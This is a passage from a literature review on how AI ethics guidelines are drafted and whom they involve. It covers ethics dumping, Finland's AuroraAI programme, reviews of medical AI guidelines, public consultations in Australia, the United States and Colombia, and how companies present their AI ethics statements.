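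Heymans and Heyman (2024), in *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*, reviewed research on a closely related problem, the interests and hidden agendas behind AI guidelines and policies. They cited the other review of 47 guidelines, by Attard-Frost and colleagues, but not the black box paper. They made a similar complaint, drawing on a 2021 article in which Ayling and Chapman argued that reviews of AI ethics documents focus on comparing principles and neglect who took part and who owned the process.

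In a footnote, Heymans and Heyman write that the European Union and other governments do disclose who took part in the expert groups and hearings behind their AI policy documents. This complicates the black box argument, because a researcher who reads only the guidelines could miss these lists. The lists would not show how the guidelines were written, however.

Heymans and Heyman are also dissatisfied with studies that infer motives from a guideline's text. They say Hagendorff and others have suggested political motives without a robust way to confirm them outside the documents. They find ethnography the most promising method, because a researcher spends time with the people who draft and argue over a policy. They found only one study that had used it to uncover hidden agendas, a 1997 study of a computer system for mental health services. An observer on a guideline committee could see much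 that Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues could not learn from the finished documents.

### Ethics dumping

Bélisle-Pipon and Victor turn from the people who write guidelines to those who have to carry them out. *Ethics dumping* originally meant moving ethically dubious research, such as a drug trial, from a country with strict oversight to one with weaker rules. In AI, they use the term for shifting ethical responsibility onto people ill-equipped to handle it. They argue that developers, guideline authors, institutions that adopt AI and governments can all do this.

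They think guideline authors do this when they publish principles too broad to act on and do not consult the people who must apply them. Their example is the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It calls on "designers, developers, and deployers" of automated systems to tell people in plain language that a system is in use, who is responsible for it and how it reached its results, but does not specify when this duty falls on the developer and when it falls on the deployer.

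Suppose a hospital buys software that decides which patients a doctor sees first. The software firm knows how the system works, and the hospital knows the patients. Each might reasonably expect the other to write the notice, and the Blueprint gives them no way to decide who should. If neither writes it, the patients who are seen last never learn that software made that decision.

The gap is real but is weak evidence about closed drafting. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor do not show that the White House failed to consult people, or that consultation would have produced a clearer text. The best evidence linking consultation to clearer guidelines is still the earlier finding that guidelines with stakeholder engagement were easier to apply, and that link may not be causal.

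The parties that receive the responsibility are not always weak, either. Developers are among those left to interpret the Blueprint, but the same article also describes a developer dumping responsibility on others. OpenAI built a watermark that would have made ChatGPT's text traceable, but held it back after almost 30% of surveyed users said they would use the product less, which left other people to find their own ways of detecting AI-written text. A company of that size can probably work out what a vague guideline requires of it, but a small clinic may have no one to do this.

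Bélisle-Pipon and Victor concede that passing on responsibility is sometimes unavoidable and even necessary. A national guideline cannot settle every case in advance, so someone closer to the case has to judge. They consider this acceptable if that person also gets enough support and resources. Guideline writers would therefore have to find out what users can manage, which is a reason to consult those users even if they have nothing to add about the principles.

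### Finland's AuroraAI

Their longest example is AuroraAI, a Finnish government plan to use AI to point citizens to services that suited their circumstances, such as starting school, building a family or retiring. Leikas, Johri and colleagues (2022), in *Governing Ethical AI Transformation*, explain that the system would group people by several aspects of their wellbeing and use the groups to suggest services. This raises questions about privacy and about who decides what a person's wellbeing consists of.

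Bélisle-Pipon and Victor criticise the programme for setting up its central ethics board only after work had progressed significantly. The board had limited influence over goals and decisions that others had already settled, and the public had little part in its deliberations. They conclude that the programme left local users and communities to manage ethical problems that designers and policymakers should have handled.

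Leikas and colleagues, two of whom worked for the Finnish finance ministry and the state's population data agency, present the programme more favourably. They describe it as a joint development and stress its aim of letting everyone take part in developing services. These are mostly statements of intent, and they don't rule out that the board arrived too late to change much. But Bélisle-Pipon and Victor do not identify a user or local office that had to take on a responsibility it couldn't handle, so the case supports their complaint about late, top-down oversight better than it supports the claim of dumping. Bélisle-Pipon and Victor also use the case to illustrate how governments run AI programmes, rather than how authors write guidelines.

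Leikas and colleagues agree with the black box paper about how guidelines are made. They write that most guidelines come from discussions among industry and academic experts and rarely include feedback from users or citizens, though they give no count.

They also describe a small Finnish study that suggests what citizens might contribute. As part of a project to produce ethical guidelines for public-sector AI, Drobotowicz and colleagues interviewed 21 residents and held a design workshop about services in housing, health, education and social care. The participants wanted to know why a service existed, where it would store their data and whether they could discuss it with a person. Few of them mentioned bias or fairness, although these are among the most common topics in AI guidelines.

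Experts writing a guideline alone might therefore have missed the residents' wish to know what a service was for, and these residents alone might have missed discrimination, which people can suffer without realising it. With 21 interviews, the study cannot show what Finns in general think, but it gives a practical reason to involve both groups in writing guidelines.

### Guidelines for medical AI

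The closest newer evidence comes from medicine, where guideline writers have an established procedure. They choose a topic, gather the evidence, form recommendations, send them for peer review, publish them and later update them. Researchers can check a medical guideline against these steps, but AI ethics has no such agreed procedure.

*Guidelines, Consensus Statements, and Standards for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review, examined 36 such documents on AI in medicine. The documents generally described their scope and purpose well but were weaker on stakeholder involvement, rigor of development and ease of application. These findings are consistent with those of Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues, who had examined similar features.

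A 2026 review, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, covers only reporting guidelines for studies of AI in healthcare. These are checklists of what researchers should include when they publish a study. Several reviewers independently scored the guidelines with AGREE II, a standard instrument for judging the quality of clinical guidelines, and they too found stakeholder involvement poor.

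The reviewers attribute this mainly to the checklists' origins. Many began in computing or engineering groups, led by data scientists and specialists in research methods. Clinical guidelines usually also involve clinicians and patient representatives, but the AI groups may have had no formal way to include them. A team of engineers may fail to consult patients without any bad faith, because nobody in their field does. In that case, a required procedure could help more than accusations of ethics washing.

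Both reviews assess how guidelines are written, so they are a fairer test of the black box finding than any of the studies below. But they apply medicine's standards, which are stricter than any in AI ethics, so a medical checklist that scores poorly might still have been written with more outsiders than a typical company's list of principles. The reviews show that the problem persists in one field, but they cannot be used to update the original figures of 38% for stakeholder engagement and 9% for citizen involvement.

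### Public consultations in three countries

Governments often do ask the public about AI. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three consultations: an Australian discussion paper on responsible AI, an American request for comment on AI models whose weights anyone can download, and a Colombian roadmap for the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI. They looked at how each government invited comments, what information it provided, who responded and whether it used the responses.

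Australia received 510 submissions, about one for every 50,000 people. The United States received 326, about one for every million people, and Colombia received 73, about one for every 700,000. None of the governments advertised its consultation widely. The respondents also differed a lot between countries.

| Share of published responses | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
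| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Companies | 24% | 9% | 25% |
| Universities and research groups | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Charities and civil society | 14% | 5% | 4% |

The Colombian figure for individuals is too low for a fair comparison, because the government asked respondents which sector they worked in. A lecturer who answered as a private citizen could therefore be counted under universities. Still, almost 80% of respondents claimed expertise in education, research or innovation, so the consultation did not reach a cross-section of the country.

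Australia also held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 smaller round tables with about 200 in total. Aaronson and Moreno could not verify who attended because the government released no details of the participants. The process was otherwise open, with 447 submissions published, but outsiders cannot tell whether the people who spoke to ministers in person were mostly citizens or mostly lobbyists.

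Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the officials did not respond to what they heard. Aaronson had already co-written *Missing Persons*, which reached a similar conclusion about national AI strategies. The newer paper covers fewer countries in more detail. It also probably makes governments look better than they are, since the researchers chose countries that publish the comments they receive. Canada, for example, withholds them for privacy reasons.

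Most of this concerns government policy rather than guidelines, although the Colombian roadmap comes close to an ethics guideline. The study is most useful as a warning about how to read the original percentages. By Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues' definitions, all three consultations would probably count as stakeholder engagement, and at least the Australian and American ones as citizen involvement. A future count might therefore find citizen involvement well above 9%, even if the extra consultations had changed nothing.

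### Participation in building AI

Other studies examine who takes part in making AI systems. One often-mentioned result is that most participatory AI projects only consult people. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, a guest article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that a review of 80 participatory projects found that the vast majority asked particular communities about narrow details of implementation and gave them no real power to decide. The article does not represent the OECD's official views.

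*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) describes what appears to be the same review. By its account, the 80 items were research articles about software that academics had developed with outside participants, most of whom could not influence a project's core objectives. This finding is narrower than the guest article suggests, because it concerns academic projects whose developers chose to involve people and wrote about it, and it provides no evidence about guidelines.

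Kallina and colleagues studied commercial practice themselves. They first read 56 documents in which 29 governments, international bodies and other non-commercial organisations recommend involving stakeholders in AI development. These organisations expected five benefits:

- a fairer balance of power over decisions
- a better understanding of the setting in which people will use a system
- earlier warning of risks
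- more understanding and trust
- more public scrutiny

The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. Most survey questions were about one system the respondent had worked on, to stop people from describing ideals. Companies involved stakeholders mainly for commercial reasons, such as giving customers what they wanted or complying with rules. Commercial interests also discouraged wider involvement. For instance, a company might test an automated hiring tool with the recruiters who will buy it but never speak to the applicants the tool rejects.

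The sample is not representative. Kallina's team recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Prolific could not filter for AI workers, so the team relied partly on people's own descriptions of their experience. But an earlier study by Groves and colleagues, which the team cite, also found that public participation was rare in companies, even though its interviewees were chosen for their favourable attitude to participation.

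Kallina and colleagues studied product development and did not check whether the 29 organisations had followed their own advice when writing the 56 documents. They do remark that writers of guidance for AI developers often get little input from commercial practice. Engineers are easy to overlook in a debate about citizens. They have more power than most of the people affected by AI, but if guideline writers don't consult them either, it is not surprising that they find the guidelines too abstract to use.

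### What companies publish

In the original study, the private sector was the least likely to engage stakeholders, so newer evidence about companies would be especially valuable. Ye and Friginal (2026), in *Engaging stakeholders, shaping AI ethics*, seem at first to provide it. They analysed 122 AI ethics statements from 50 companies, almost 266,000 words in all, which they collected in May and June 2024.

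However, their "engagement" is a linguistic term for how writers use words to position themselves towards other people's views. Both "we are committed to" and "a May 2020 study showed that" count as engagement. A company could therefore use many such phrases without having spoken to anyone outside.

The study does show how companies address different readers. They tended to give customers and outside developers practical details, such as how they protect data and what has changed in a product. When they addressed society, interest groups or academics, they more often outlined broad plans. This fits the suspicion that companies treat the public as an audience for their principles, but a company that had consulted the public at length could write in the same way.

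How Ye and Friginal assembled their sample reveals more about the black box problem than their main results do. They began with 56 prominent AI developers from two industry lists and searched each company's website for English-language documents on AI ethics. They found documents for only 18. For the other 38, their search terms turned up no English-language statement whose authorship or method anyone could examine. They then asked ChatGPT for more companies, including large users of AI such as Mastercard, and found documents for 32 of the 62 it suggested.

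The guest article on the OECD's site is more hopeful, claiming that every major AI lab now holds some form of public consultation. If true, this would be a marked change from the guidelines that Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues read. But the article names no lab and describes no consultation, so a reader cannot tell whether any consultation affected a company's principles or whether the labs simply asked people what they thought of a product.
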